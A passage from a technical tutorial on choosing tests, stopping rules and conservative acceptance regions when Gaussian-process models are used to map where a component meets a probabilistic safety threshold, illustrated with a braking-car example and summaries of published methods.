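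The rule of Zanette and colleagues, called RMILE, selects the test that should enlarge the accepted region most. The expected size of that region after a test at x\* is

Σ Φ( (μ(x) − bσ₊(x) − γ) · √(σ²(x\*) + ε²) / |c(x, x\*)| ),

where the sum runs over all conditions x. Each term is the probability that the software will accept x once the result is in.

Candidates A and B show how these scores depend on the quality of a test. To keep the calculation short, we assume the conditions are unconnected, so a test affects only the condition where it takes place.

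| Runs averaged in each test | Fall in misclassification probability, A | Fall in misclassification probability, B | Chance of accepting A | Chance of accepting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.003 | practically zero | 0.0006% |
| 25 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 7.5% | 2.6% |

When each test is a single run, stepwise uncertainty reduction and RMILE both select B. When each test averages 25 runs, both select A, because 25 runs could well settle which side of the boundary A is on. The straddle rule selects B both times because its formula does not include the precision of the next result. Look-ahead rules are therefore most useful when the tester can vary the number of runs per test or when some tests are much noisier than others.

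RMILE can stall if the initial model is wrong. If the Gaussian process initially accepts every condition, no test can enlarge the accepted region, and the rule may keep testing the conditions that look best. Zanette and colleagues therefore use a tiny multiple of σ as the score whenever the expected gain is smaller. They proved that, with this safeguard, the loop eventually tests every grid point as often as needed, even if the Gaussian process models the function poorly. The proof does not include an estimate of how long this takes.

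In their experiments, RMILE started from a condition known to be acceptable and extended the accepted region outwards, while the straddle rule and LSE spread their early tests more widely. RMILE found the target region with fewer tests on two standard test functions. The comparison somewhat favours RMILE, because they judged every method by the cautious acceptance rule in step 6, which RMILE is designed to satisfy.

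One of their applications closely resembles a satisfaction map. Its axes are the precision of two sensors in an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and each test simulates 500 encounters and returns the share that end in a near collision. They convert this share y to −ln(y/(1 − y)) and look for values above 1, which correspond to a near-collision probability below 0.27, or a satisfaction probability above 0.73. This is a much easier target than 0.99, where 500 encounters would contain about five failures and the converted value would be about 4.5 times as noisy as at 0.73. At 0.999, about 61% of tests would contain no failures, so the converted value would be infinite.

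### How many tests the problem requires

Theoretical results help explain when choosing tests carefully saves many tests and when it saves few. Bachoc and colleagues studied noise-free tests of a function whose steepness has a known limit. Their algorithm divides the map into boxes and tests each one. It discards any box in which the function could not reach the threshold, then splits the remaining boxes and repeats.

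Suppose the tester of the braking car knows that the mean margin changes by at most 5.5 metres for each m/s of speed and by at most 10 metres for each unit of noise. At 15 m/s and noise 1, the mean margin is 43.8 metres, which is 32 metres above the boundary value. It can fall by at most 31 metres between that point and 17 m/s at noise 3, so a single test that measured the mean margin exactly would rule out any boundary between 13 and 17 m/s at noise levels up to 3.

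In the worst case, though, choosing tests this way does no better than a uniform grid, apart from a constant factor. If only the function's steepness is limited, any method needs a number of tests proportional to 1/τ^d to locate the boundary to within τ in the function's value. If the rate at which the slope changes is also limited, the number is proportional to 1/τ^(d/2). This is because the function might lie exactly at the threshold everywhere except for one small bump, which the tester can find only by testing everywhere.

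In most satisfaction maps, the function crosses the threshold cleanly, so the tests can concentrate on a thin strip around the boundary. For a large class of convex functions, this lowers the exponent from d/2 to (d − 1)/2. With two axes (d = 2), halving τ takes about 1.4 times as many tests instead of twice as many. A tester can therefore expect to save the most tests where performance drops steeply through the threshold, and far fewer where it stays near 0.99 over a wide area.

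*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation* (Mason, Camilleri and colleagues, 2022) made this precise for individual problems. If the conditions are unconnected, each one needs a number of noisy tests proportional to 1/gap², where the gap is the distance between its true value and the threshold. If the predictions for A, B and C were exactly right, the best plan would use more than 99% of its tests on A.

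That plan depends on the gaps, which are unknown at the start, so Mason and colleagues approximate it in rounds. Each round uses roughly four times as many tests as the last to resolve gaps half as large, then drops the conditions it has settled. For functions that are linear in known features, the number of tests matches the theoretical minimum up to logarithmic factors. The method also handles functions that the kernel can only approximate, but it then cannot settle conditions whose gaps are too small.

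Their bound is never worse than the one for LSE, and the two are similar only if every condition is equally far from the threshold. The practical gain was less clear, since their method performed very similarly to truncated variance reduction on random functions with 200 conditions and heavy noise.

### Maps without a grid and maps with many axes

The guarantee for LSE covers a finite list of conditions, but speed and noise can take any value, and a fine grid takes longer to compute. Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee*, avoid the grid with the rule

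σ / max(η, |μ − γ|),

where η is a small positive number. Without η, this would rank conditions exactly as the misclassification rule does. The lower limit on the denominator stops the score from staying high at a condition that is almost exactly on the boundary. In the example above, the rule selects A if η is 0.1 and B if it is 0.3.

They proved that after enough tests the rule classifies, with a chosen confidence, any condition more than 2η from the threshold, while closer conditions may stay undecided. The confidence applies to each condition separately, whereas LSE's guarantee covers the whole list at once.

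One of their experiments resembles a satisfaction map for a learned component. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits and looked for the combinations of scaling, rotation and shear at which its error rate stays below 4%. Their rule did better than the straddle rule, LSE, truncated variance reduction and RMILE on this and five other problems. The largest gains came where the target region consisted of many small patches making up less than 8% of the space, because the other methods sometimes settled on one patch and missed the rest. The improvement was smaller on the digit problem, where the target region was in one piece. They selected η from five values but left the other methods at their recommended settings, which may account for some of the difference.

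Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues (2026) found in *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* that, with many axes, the straddle rule often did no better than random testing, because σ was large almost everywhere and made all the scores nearly equal. Their method keeps a set of small boxes, each with its own Gaussian process. It centres every box on the point that seems closest to the threshold, enlarges the boxes that appear to contain the boundary and replaces the others. It was at least as accurate as the alternatives on most of the eight test problems, which had 10 to 1,000 axes. With 10 axes it took 4.2 minutes, compared with 0.1 minutes for the straddle rule, and with 200 axes it took more than 16 hours.

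Their accuracy guarantee applies only outside the boxes. They argue that the boxes fill a negligible part of the space, but that part lies around the boundary, which a safety tester cares about most. Where possible, screening the conditions down to a few axes is usually better.

All these methods treat the random factors within a run as noise, but in simulation the tester can often set those factors too. *Bayesian Active Learning of (small) Quantile Sets through Expected Estimator Modification* (2025) uses a Gaussian process that takes both the operating conditions and the random factors as inputs to find the conditions under which the probability of a bad outcome stays below a limit. For the braking car, the tester would choose the speed, the noise level and the detector's error in each run, and then compute the satisfaction probability from the assumed distribution of that error. The tester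 can then test rare large errors directly instead of waiting for them to occur, but the map's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the assumed distribution.

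## Choosing tests when results are only pass or fail

When a run returns only pass or fail, the noise is large compared with what the tester wants to measure. A single result has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the satisfaction probability. Letham and colleagues study perception experiments in which people who notice nothing still guess right half the time, so the probability of a correct answer ranges only from 0.5 to 1. At the middle of that range, 0.75, the standard deviation of one answer is 0.43, nearly as large as the range itself.

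At a pass probability of 0.99, the standard deviation of a single result falls to 0.10, but the tester now has to tell 0.99 from 0.98, and almost every run passes. In fifty runs, a component at 0.99 fails 0.5 times on average and has a 61% chance of not failing at all. A component at 0.98 also has a 36% chance of passing all fifty.

Look-ahead rules are also harder to compute with pass/fail results than with margins, because the variance after a test depends on the result and the updated model has no exact formula. The software would have to refit the map twice for every candidate test, once assuming a pass and once assuming a fail, which adds up to many thousands of refits over a campaign.

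### A formula for the updated classification

Letham and colleagues avoided this problem. Many look-ahead rules need only the updated probability that each condition lies above the threshold, not the whole updated map, and that probability does have a closed form.

In the model, a test passes when the latent value at the tested condition, plus standard normal noise, is above zero. Another condition meets the contract when its latent value is above γ. Both events depend on normal variables, and the Gaussian process gives their correlation, so standard software can quickly compute the probability that both happen from the bivariate normal distribution.

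For a test at x\* and any condition x, let

a = μ(x\*) / √(1 + σ²(x\*))

h = (μ(x) − γ) / σ(x)

ρ = c(x, x\*) / (σ(x) √(1 + σ²(x\*))).

The test passes with probability Φ(a), and x is currently above the threshold with probability Φ(h). Let B be the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ fall below a and h respectively. Then

P(x above threshold, given a pass) = B / Φ(a)

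P(x above threshold, given a fail) = (Φ(h) − B) / (1 − Φ(a)).

(Letham and colleagues write the equivalent formulas for the probability of being below the threshold.) The result is exact if the current latent values follow a normal distribution. In practice they follow one only approximately, for the reasons given under smoothed model checking.

Candidates A and B from the straddle example show how lopsided the updates are. A has a predicted latent value of 2.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and B has a predicted value of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.9. The threshold is 2.326.

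| Candidate | Chance of a pass | Probability above threshold now | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.1% | 64.4% | 64.6% | 44% |
| B | 77% | 7.0% | 9.1% | 0.1% |

A pass at A changes almost nothing. A fail changes a lot, but happens less than once in a hundred runs.

### Three rules built on the formula

Two of the rules measure the doubt left in the map, Q, and score a test by how much it should reduce that doubt:

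score = Q(now) − Φ(a) · Q(after a pass) − (1 − Φ(a)) · Q(after a fail).

- Global uncertainty reduction is stepwise uncertainty reduction adapted to pass/fail results, so Q is the sum of the misclassification probabilities.
- Global mutual information takes Q as the sum of the binary entropies.
- Expected volume change adds up the probabilities of being above the threshold, which gives the expected size of the acceptable region. It scores a test by the average amount, up or down, by which the result would change that size.

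In the experiments, each sum ran over 500 evenly spread conditions. The first two rules also have localized versions, which count only the effect at the tested condition.

If A and B are unconnected to each other and to the rest of the map, their scores are as follows.

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty reduction | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.0012 | 0.025 |
| Volume change | 0.004 | 0.03 |

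B scores zero under uncertainty reduction because neither result would raise its probability above one half. The map would classify B as below the threshold either way, so the expected misclassification probability would not change. If tests returned margins, a sufficiently extreme result could always reverse the classification, so the score would be small but never zero. Entropy and volume also respond to changes in probability that don't reverse the classification, and both rules strongly favor B.

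Anyone programming these rules should start from the formulas for the updated probabilities, because the written-out scores in the supplement to Letham and colleagues' paper contain sign errors. For example, the mutual information score adds the entropy after a fail instead of subtracting it.

### The benchmarks

Letham and colleagues compared the rules on three artificial problems with two, six and eight axes. The problems with two and eight axes imitate perception experiments and have a threshold of 0.75. The six-axis problem is a standard test function converted to probabilities, with a threshold of 0.5. They ran each rule 280 times, starting each run with 10 evenly spread tests. They scored the rules by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability that a condition is on one side of the threshold and the truth (1 if it is, 0 if it isn't).

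With two axes, every rule designed to find a boundary clearly beat evenly spread tests, and the straddle rule and localized mutual information were among the best. With eight axes, the straddle rule and both localized rules did worse than evenly spread tests. Localized mutual information also did much worse on the problem with six axes. Global mutual information and expected volume change did well throughout.

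Global uncertainty reduction was less consistent. On the problem with eight axes it seemed to explore too little, as one would expect from a rule that assigns no value to a test like the one at B. A version by Lyu and colleagues that approximates the updated map generally did better than the exact one. Letham and colleagues suggest that the approximation errors encouraged exploration.

Two other rules reduce uncertainty about the whole map without regard to the threshold. On the problems with many axes, they did significantly worse than evenly spread tests.

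The last comparison used a vision task. One of the researchers looked at 1,000 faint striped patterns and had to say which half of each image was scrambled. The patterns varied in eight properties, including contrast, size and position on the screen. Letham and colleagues fitted a model to the answers using six of those properties, then drew simulated answers from it to test the rules. The straddle and localized rules again failed to beat evenly spread tests, and the global rules did best. The fitted function is based on a real observer's answers, but it is smooth and comes from the same kind of Gaussian process that the rules assume, so it is an easier test than a component with abrupt failures.

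### Why some rules keep testing the edges

On the problem with six axes, localized mutual information placed 99% of its tests near an edge, meaning within 5% of the end of at least one axis. The figure was 80% for global mutual information, 55% for expected volume change and 47% for evenly spread tests. Geometry explains the 47%, because a random point avoids the outer 5% at both ends of all six axes with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%.

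Conditions at the edge have neighbours on fewer sides, so the map is least certain there. A test at the edge reveals a lot about the edge but little about the interior. A localized rule counts only the information gained where the test is run, so it selects edge conditions. With precise measurements, a few tests would reduce the uncertainty there enough for the rule to select interior conditions instead. Pass/fail results are so noisy that, with many axes, the uncertainty never falls that far.

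A large first batch of evenly spread tests gives some protection if the sampling rule turns out to suit the component badly. With a budget of 750 tests on the six-axis problem, localized mutual information did much worse than evenly spread tests when it started from 10 of them, but slightly better when it started from 250. It still didn't match the global rules, whose results hardly changed for first batches of up to 250, so a large first batch does them little harm.

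### Evenly spread tests as a baseline

Letham and colleagues conclude that every comparison of sampling rules should include random or evenly spread tests, and note that much of the literature has left them out. Evenly spread tests are a weak baseline for finding the single best point of a function, but broad coverage helps much more in finding a boundary, because a boundary runs through the whole space.

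Few testers have the resources to run a second campaign just to compare rules for choosing tests. They can compare them with fewer resources by copying the design of the vision study: fit a map to the first batch, treat that map as if it were the component, and let each rule choose tests on it with simulated results. A rule that can't beat evenly spread tests in simulation is unlikely to beat them on the real component.

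The number of axes matters more than the choice among good rules. A budget of 750 tests allows a grid with about 27 levels per axis when there are two axes, but only about 2.3 when there are eight. Even with real-valued results, Ngo and colleagues found that the straddle rule identified almost none of the region above the threshold when there were 1,000 axes. They developed their own method, which uses small local boxes, for normally distributed noise. They expect its guarantee to need only minor changes for some other kinds of noise, which would include pass/fail results coded as 0 and 1, but the guarantee doesn't make the method efficient when nearly every result is a 1.

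### Adding what the tester already knows

Early in a pass/fail campaign, a run of passes could come from a component that always passes or from one that has been lucky. *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (Wu, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by fitting one latent function to two kinds of data. It handles pass/fail results in the usual way and treats known values as measurements with a chosen error. In a perception experiment, for example, the probability of a correct answer is known to be 0.5 when there is nothing to see.

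On test problems with two and four axes and a threshold of 0.75, this improved both global mutual information and expected volume change compared with a simpler trick, in which the software adds invented passes and fails at the same conditions. The error set for the known values must not be too small. When Wu and colleagues made it very small, the model used its flexibility to fit those values and adapted slowly to real results.

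For the braking car, a tester could safely record the near-certain failure at 30 m/s and noise 4 without running the test. Recording a near-certain pass this way is riskier, because a wrong assumption would raise the estimated pass rate at every nearby condition.

The same approach can combine runs that return a margin with runs that return only pass or fail, as long as both depend on the same latent function. The approach also helps when a person judges each run. In a study of perceived surface roughness, Wu and colleagues improved the fit by recording how confident people were in each answer.

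### Thresholds of 0.99 and above

The main benchmarks used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. The global rules generally stayed ahead when Letham and colleagues varied the threshold, but safety contracts set thresholds close to 1, where each result is less informative. One pass/fail result where the pass probability is 0.75 gives as much information about the latent value as about seven or eight results at 0.99, or nearly fifty at 0.999. The rankings from these benchmarks may still apply to a safety contract, but the number of tests it needs will be different.

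The best remedy is still to record margins, provided the guarantee has one and the noise model is right.

Without margins, the tester can learn more by testing slightly beyond the boundary, where failures are common enough to be informative. At noise 3, the braking car's satisfaction probability is 0.99 at 18.7 m/s and 0.90 at 20.1 m/s. Suppose the latent values at both speeds have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.92, as the kernel with a length scale of 5 m/s implies. One run at 18.7 m/s then reduces the variance at that speed by about 1.8%, while one run at 20.1 m/s reduces it by about 6.7%. A global look-ahead rule accounts for this difference, but the straddle rule doesn't.

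The saving depends entirely on the link between the two speeds. The late detections described earlier, which make 2% of runs fail under all conditions, would lower the satisfaction probability at 18.7 m/s from 0.99 to about 0.97, which breaks the contract. At 20.1 m/s they would lower it from 0.90 to 0.88, which is easy to mistake for a slightly different slope. The tester should therefore use some of the budget for runs at the conditions they hope to accept.

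### Repeating a condition or trying a new one

Lyu and Ludkovski (2020), in *Adaptive Batching for Gaussian Process Surrogates*, recommend few repeats while exploring and more near the boundary. If one run has noise variance v, then r runs at a condition reduce its variance from σ² to

σ² · (v/r) / (v/r + σ²).

Halving the variance σ² of the latent value at an operating condition takes v/σ² runs, where v is the noise variance of one run. When the pass probability is near 0.99, a pass/fail result is roughly as informative as a measurement of the latent value with v = 14. Halving the variance then takes about 17 runs where the standard deviation is still 0.9, but about 350 where it has already fallen to 0.2.

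One of their schemes sets a target for the remaining uncertainty, chooses the number of repeats to match, and lowers the target as the map improves. A simpler one never reduces the number of repeats from one test to the next. With such schemes, they grouped about 100,000 simulations into a few hundred distinct conditions with little loss of accuracy. This mainly saved computing time.

Repeats can also improve accuracy. In *Replication or exploration?*, Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017) worked out when the next run should repeat an old condition if the goal is an accurate map overall. The choice depends on how noisy the alternatives are. In one example, two versions of a problem had the same noise at the five tested conditions but different noise at the conditions in between, and the best next run was a repeat in one version and a new condition in the other. For pass/fail results, the latent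 noise is greatest where almost every run passes or almost every run fails, so repeating a run at a condition with occasional failures can be better than trying a new condition where failure is very rare.

Single runs at two conditions much closer together than the length scale give nearly the same information as two runs at one of them. With a length scale of 5 m/s, the kernel value for speeds 0.5 m/s apart is 0.99. Spreading runs over this range loses almost no information and may reveal a sudden drop in the pass rate that repeats would miss. Repeats make more sense on a test track, where changing the conditions takes time, or when the tester wants a failure count that doesn't depend on the kernel.

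### Making rare failures common

In simulation, the tester can often control the random factors within a run. Importance sampling uses this control to draw the factors from a distribution that makes failures more likely. To correct for the extra failures, the tester weights each failure by the probability density of its random factors in normal use divided by their density in the tests.

When the braking car's satisfaction probability is 0.99, the car fails if the detector reports the obstacle at least 11.6 metres closer than it does on average. If the tester draws the detector's errors from a normal distribution centred on −11.6 metres instead of zero, half the runs fail, and each run contributes as much to estimating the failure probability as about 37 ordinary runs.

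This works badly if the component also fails for a reason the tester didn't foresee. A safer choice is to draw half the errors from the original distribution, which keeps every weight below 2. Each run is then as informative as about 16 ordinary ones, and unexpected failures can still appear.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use such a mixture when nobody knows in advance where the failures are. Their random factors are the starting conditions of a run. They first look for failures with the straddle rule, replacing some of its choices with random ones so that it doesn't get stuck. They then draw a simple shape around the failures and take some of the later samples from inside it. The result is an upper bound on the failure probability:

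weighted failure rate + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)),

where V is the variance of the weighted results, W is the largest possible weight, N is the number of runs and 1 − β is the confidence.

In a cruise-control braking problem with a failure probability of 0.00845, the bound approached the true value much faster than one from ordinary random tests. The gain was small for a drone with 12 state variables, where the shape had missed some of the failures. After a million runs, the bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from ordinary tests and a true value of about 0.0137.

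Because of the last term, the bound requires many runs at each condition on the map. With W = 2 and 95% confidence, the term adds 0.058 after 300 runs and takes about 17,000 runs to fall to 0.001. A few hundred weighted runs can therefore improve the estimate at one condition, but they can't certify a pass rate of 0.99 there with this bound. The method in *Bayesian Active Learning of (small) Quantile Sets through Expected Estimator Modification* pools information across conditions, but it requires real-valued outputs, and its introductory example allows a failure probability of 5%.

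### Batches and parallel simulation

*Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) explains that batch methods for real-valued results rely on the variance not depending on the results. Pass/fail results do affect the variance, so this shortcut is unavailable. Ten tests have 1,024 possible combinations of passes and fails, and each leads to a different map.

One way to restore the shortcut is to treat passes and fails as 1 and 0 and fit an ordinary Gaussian process to them, as Dietrich and colleagues do. That model assumes equal noise everywhere, but the standard deviation of a result is 0.5 where the pass probability is 0.5 and 0.1 where it is 0.99. The model is adequate for finding roughly where failures begin, but not for locating the boundary where the pass probability is 0.99.

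The tester can also choose the first test, assume its result, update the map and choose the next. Near a high threshold, the obvious assumption is a pass. If all ten conditions have a satisfaction probability of 0.99, ten passes occur 90% of the time. At 0.90 they occur only 35% of the time, so the assumption suits small batches. The tester must replace the assumed results with the real ones before fitting the map again. The clustering that Piho and Hillston use needs no assumed results, but it does not account for how one test affects the value of another.

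Tests often don't need to be chosen in fixed batches. The global rules took less than a second to choose a test after 250 results, so if a simulation takes a minute, each machine can request a new test as soon as it finishes. The rule then uses assumed results for the runs still in progress.

A much cruder plan may be enough when the simulator is very fast. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a company study of pick-and-place robot arms, first ran 10,000 evenly spread simulations on each of two robots. For one robot, which had eight parameters, the software divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins and found those with success rates between 30% and 70%. It then placed 10,000 more runs where these ranges overlapped. The whole campaign took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

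With the extra runs, a simple failure model ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one 78.0% of the time, up from 75.4%. Some of that gain may come from having more data rather than from where the runs took place. The bins also average over all the other parameters, so a bin with a 50% success rate can contain conditions that always succeed and others that always fail. The bins still narrow the search when the boundary is at 50%. With a 99% threshold, however, a bin could pass on average while containing a small group of conditions in which the robot nearly always drops the object.

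## Deciding when to stop and which conditions to accept

The tester eventually has to stop and declare an accepted region. Both decisions involve two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The threshold of 0.99 is the fraction of runs on which the component must succeed under a given condition, and the confidence, say 95%, is how sure the tester is that it meets that threshold.

### A spent budget and full classification

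The simplest rule is to stop when the budget runs out. This makes the amount of testing predictable but does not guarantee the quality of the map. The tester may still have a wide band of undecided conditions, or may have used half the runs after the map stopped improving.

Another common rule is to stop when every condition has been classified at the chosen per-condition confidence, meaning that its interval μ ± bσ lies wholly on one side of the threshold. Testing may never end under this rule. In the braking example, the satisfaction probability at 20 m/s and noise 2.5 is 0.9902, and the latent value is only 0.007 above the threshold. Without information from neighbouring conditions, the tester would need almost 80,000 margin runs there to classify the condition with a 95% interval.

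Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025) tried this rule on standard test functions in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*. Testing stopped early without measurement noise, but often used the whole budget with it. The main exception was the method of Mason and colleagues, which stops more easily because, like LSE, it never revises a verdict. A tolerance band is a safer way to make stopping easier.

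### A small expected misclassified volume

The tester can also stop when the map as a whole is accurate enough, for example when the average misclassification probability falls below 1%. This average is the model's estimate of the share of the map that is misclassified.

Suppose the predictions for the braking car are exactly right but have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the latent scale everywhere. On a map covering speeds from 10 to 30 m/s and noise from 0 to 4, the expected misclassified share is about 1.5%. This share is proportional to the standard deviation, so reaching 1% means cutting the standard deviation to 0.2, which takes a little over twice as many runs near the boundary.

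This rule does stop, because a few conditions that remain uncertain hardly affect the average. But it treats wrongly accepting a condition and wrongly refusing one as equally bad, and 1% of the map could account for much of the driving.

*Bayesian Active Learning of (small) Quantile Sets through Expected Estimator Modification* uses a related quantity, an estimate of how much the set could still change. The search works through a series of intermediate sets and moves on when this estimate falls to one third, or to one fifth for the final set. If a new batch leaves fewer than 10% or more than 75% of the sample points in the current set, the algorithm returns to an earlier stage because that stage may have lost information.

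### The (ε, δ)-accurate criterion

Ishibashi and colleagues wanted a rule that stops despite noise and still makes a promise about every condition at once. They allow a band of width ε centred on the threshold. For each condition, the Gaussian process gives three probabilities:

- π_H, that the value is above the threshold
- π_L, that it is at or below the threshold
- π_U, that it is within ε/2 of the threshold

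Each condition gets whichever of the labels H, L and U has the highest probability. A classification is ε-accurate if every label is correct, so every condition labelled U must lie in the band.

The score for a condition is

r = min(π_H, π_L, 1 − π_U),

which equals the probability that its label is wrong. The next test goes to the condition with the highest score, and testing stops when

1 − Σ r ≥ δ,

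where the sum runs over all conditions. At that point the whole classification is ε-accurate with probability at least δ. The proof simply adds up the individual error probabilities, as a designer does when dividing an allowed failure probability among components, so it holds however the errors are correlated. (Here δ is the confidence itself, such as 0.99, although many papers use the symbol for the probability of error.)

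The band prevents the search from getting stuck at a condition whose prediction equals the threshold. With the same tolerance band as for LSE, from 0.99 to 0.995, the latent threshold is again 2.451 and ε is 0.25. If the prediction at a condition is 2.451, its score r is 0.5 when the standard deviation is 0.2, 0.21 at 0.1 and 0.012 at 0.05. Its misclassification probability stays at 0.5 throughout. The tester can accept conditions labelled U as well as H, since with this band both labels imply a satisfaction probability above 0.99.

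This guarantee can require many runs. With 400 conditions and δ = 0.99, the average score must be at most 0.000025. The condition in the middle of the band reaches that average only when its standard deviation falls to about 0.03. That takes as much information as 1,100 margin runs or roughly 20,000 pass/fail runs at that condition, although runs at nearby conditions can supply part of it.

Ishibashi and colleagues usually set ε through L, which they interpret as the minimum number of observations per condition, and they use L = 5 in their main experiments. For 400 conditions, a prior standard deviation of 1 and tests that return margins, this makes ε about 3.4. A band centred on a threshold of 0.99 would then run from a satisfaction probability of 0.73 to 0.99997. A safety tester should therefore derive ε from the contract and accept that testing will take longer.

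The experiments used grids of 400 conditions and measurements from two silicon ingots, where the task was to find regions too contaminated for solar cells. Ishibashi and colleagues judged accuracy by the F-score, which combines the share of accepted conditions that are truly good with the share of good conditions accepted. Their criterion generally stopped testing once the F-score had levelled off. An older criterion, which simulates possible F-scores and stops testing when their fifth percentile exceeds 0.95, usually stopped sooner. But on two of the three main test functions, the actual F-score at that point tended to be below 0.95.

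With noisy measurements, the new criterion mostly failed to stop testing when another sampling rule chose the tests. The straddle rule, for instance, gives a condition low priority once certainty reaches about 97.5%, far below what the criterion requires. Increasing the number of candidate conditions delayed stopping only slightly.

The guarantee also depends on the fitted Gaussian process. On two functions with complicated shapes, the software sometimes estimated too long a length scale from the early data, and testing stopped before the map was accurate. A larger L helped by forcing more tests before testing could stop. Setting a minimum number of runs would similarly protect any stopping rule that relies on the model's uncertainty.

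### Accepting conditions one at a time

Once testing stops, the simplest choice is to accept every condition whose mean prediction exceeds the threshold. A condition at the edge of the accepted region has an even chance of being unacceptable. If the latent prediction there is 0.3 too high, the true satisfaction probability is 0.979, and the car fails about twice as often as the contract allows.

It is safer to accept only conditions where the lower confidence limit μ − bσ exceeds the threshold. The table shows the result for the braking car if the predictions are exactly right and have a standard deviation of 0.3. The last two columns give the average range of noise levels at 20 m/s that the rule would misclassify, according to the model.

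| Accept where | Highest noise at 20 m/s | Highest noise at 25 m/s | Bad range accepted | Good range refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean exceeds threshold | 2.50 | 0.38 | 0.060 | 0.06 |
| 95% lower limit does (b = 1.645) | 2.26 | 0.13 | 0.003 | 0.25 |
| 99% lower limit does (b = 2.326) | 2.15 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.35 |

The true boundary is at the noise levels in the first row. Moving from the mean to the 95% limit reduces wrongful acceptance about 19-fold and makes wrongful refusal about four times as large. The same uncertainty costs 0.25 units of noise at both speeds, but at 25 m/s that is two thirds of the usable range. (The car's own sensors will also measure the noise imperfectly, which calls for a separate allowance.)

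More testing recovers the lost range. About ten margin runs or 140 pass/fail runs at one condition would reduce the latent standard deviation from 1 to 0.3. Halving it again to 0.15 takes roughly four times as many runs and raises the 95% limit at 20 m/s from 2.26 to 2.38.

### Why certainty at each point is not certainty for the region

A tester who is 95% sure that each condition in a region is acceptable can be almost certain that the region contains a mistake. Suppose the region has 100 conditions, each acceptable with probability 95%, and the prediction errors are independent. The probability that all 100 are acceptable is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, and about five are expected to be unacceptable.

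Predictions for neighbouring cells tend to be wrong together, because they rely on the same test results. If the errors of every pair of cells had a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all 100 are acceptable would be about 44%. At a correlation of 0.9 it would be about 81%, and with perfect correlation it would be 95%. The expected number of bad cells is five in every case, so as the correlation rises, bad cells occur less often but in larger numbers.

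In a real map, most accepted cells are far inside the boundary and almost certain to be correctly accepted, so the doubt comes mainly from those near the edge. In *Adaptive Design of Experiments for Conservative Estimation of Excursion Sets*, Azzimonti, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2016) give an example with one axis of length 1 and ten evaluations. They simulated 100 functions from the fitted Gaussian process and checked in how many of them the whole accepted region was above the threshold.

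| Probability required at each point | Chance that the whole region is good | Bad length accepted | Good length refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7% | 0.035 | 0.061 |
| 0.95 | 87% | 0.0006 | 0.168 |
| 0.987 | 95% | 0.0001 | 0.187 |

Raising the chance from 87% to 95% required little here, because the boundary crossed the axis at only a few points. With two axes, the boundary is a curve, and parts of it that are far apart can be wrong independently. If the braking car's boundary consisted of ten independent stretches, each would need a confidence of about 99.5% for the whole to reach 95%. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the limit at 20 m/s would then be a noise level of 2.12, and the tester couldn't accept 25 m/s at any noise level.

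### Computing a conservative region

The last row of Azzimonti and colleagues' example is a conservative estimate. Its definition is

the largest region C such that P(every condition in C is above the threshold) ≥ α,

where α is the required joint confidence. Bolin and Lindgren (2012), in *Excursion and contour uncertainty regions for latent Gaussian models*, gave this definition for problems such as mapping air pollution. Searching through every possible shape is impractical, so the usual methods consider only regions of the form "all conditions above the threshold with probability at least ρ". A larger ρ gives a smaller region inside the previous one.

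Azzimonti and colleagues find the right ρ by bisection:

1. Choose a value of ρ and collect the conditions that meet it.
2. Compute the joint probability that all of them are above the threshold.
3. If it is below α, raise ρ. Otherwise lower it.
4. Repeat until the region is the largest that still reaches α.

Step 2 is the hard one because it requires an integral with one dimension for each condition. The software can approximate this integral by drawing many complete functions from the Gaussian process and counting those that stay above the threshold throughout the region. Drawing each condition separately would lose the correlations between conditions.

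To avoid repeating the whole calculation, Bolin and Lindgren sort the conditions from most to least certain, add them one at a time, and update the joint probability until it falls below α. One pass also gives, for every condition, the highest joint confidence at which it would belong to the region. A tester can publish these values as a second map so that readers can choose their own α. The R package in *Calculating probabilistic excursion sets and related quantities using excursions* (2016) does this calculation.

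A cruder method needs only the individual probabilities. The tester accepts the most certain conditions first and stops before the sum of their error probabilities exceeds 1 − α. This gives the required joint confidence whatever the correlation between conditions, but on a fine grid it can leave out far more conditions than necessary, because neighboring conditions are nearly identical and the sum counts much the same uncertainty repeatedly.

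The definition of Azzimonti and colleagues also lets the tester measure a region's size with a probability distribution over the conditions instead of by area, so the tester can look for the region that covers the largest share of expected driving.

The practical case was a nuclear storage facility, where the density of plutonium oxide and the thickness of water varied. Conditions counted as safe if the neutron multiplication factor was at most 0.92, which leaves a margin below the critical value of 1. After 15 initial simulations and 60 chosen by the sampling rule, a rule designed to reduce the area of safe conditions wrongly rejected had a median error 27% lower than a rule that reduced uncertainty everywhere.

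Azzimonti and colleagues suggest that the decision to stop could also be based on the expected volumes of wrongly accepted and wrongly refused conditions. A conservative region already limits wrongful acceptance by definition, so the tester can continue until the expected volume wrongly refused is small enough. With many axes, that may take too long. In random test functions with five axes, the expected volume of good conditions refused was about a thousand times the volume accepted after 120 chosen tests.

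### Setting the confidence level from costs

Let a be the cost of accepting a bad condition and r the cost of refusing a good one. If a condition is above the threshold with probability π, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − π)a and refusing it has an expected cost of πr. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

π > a / (a + r).

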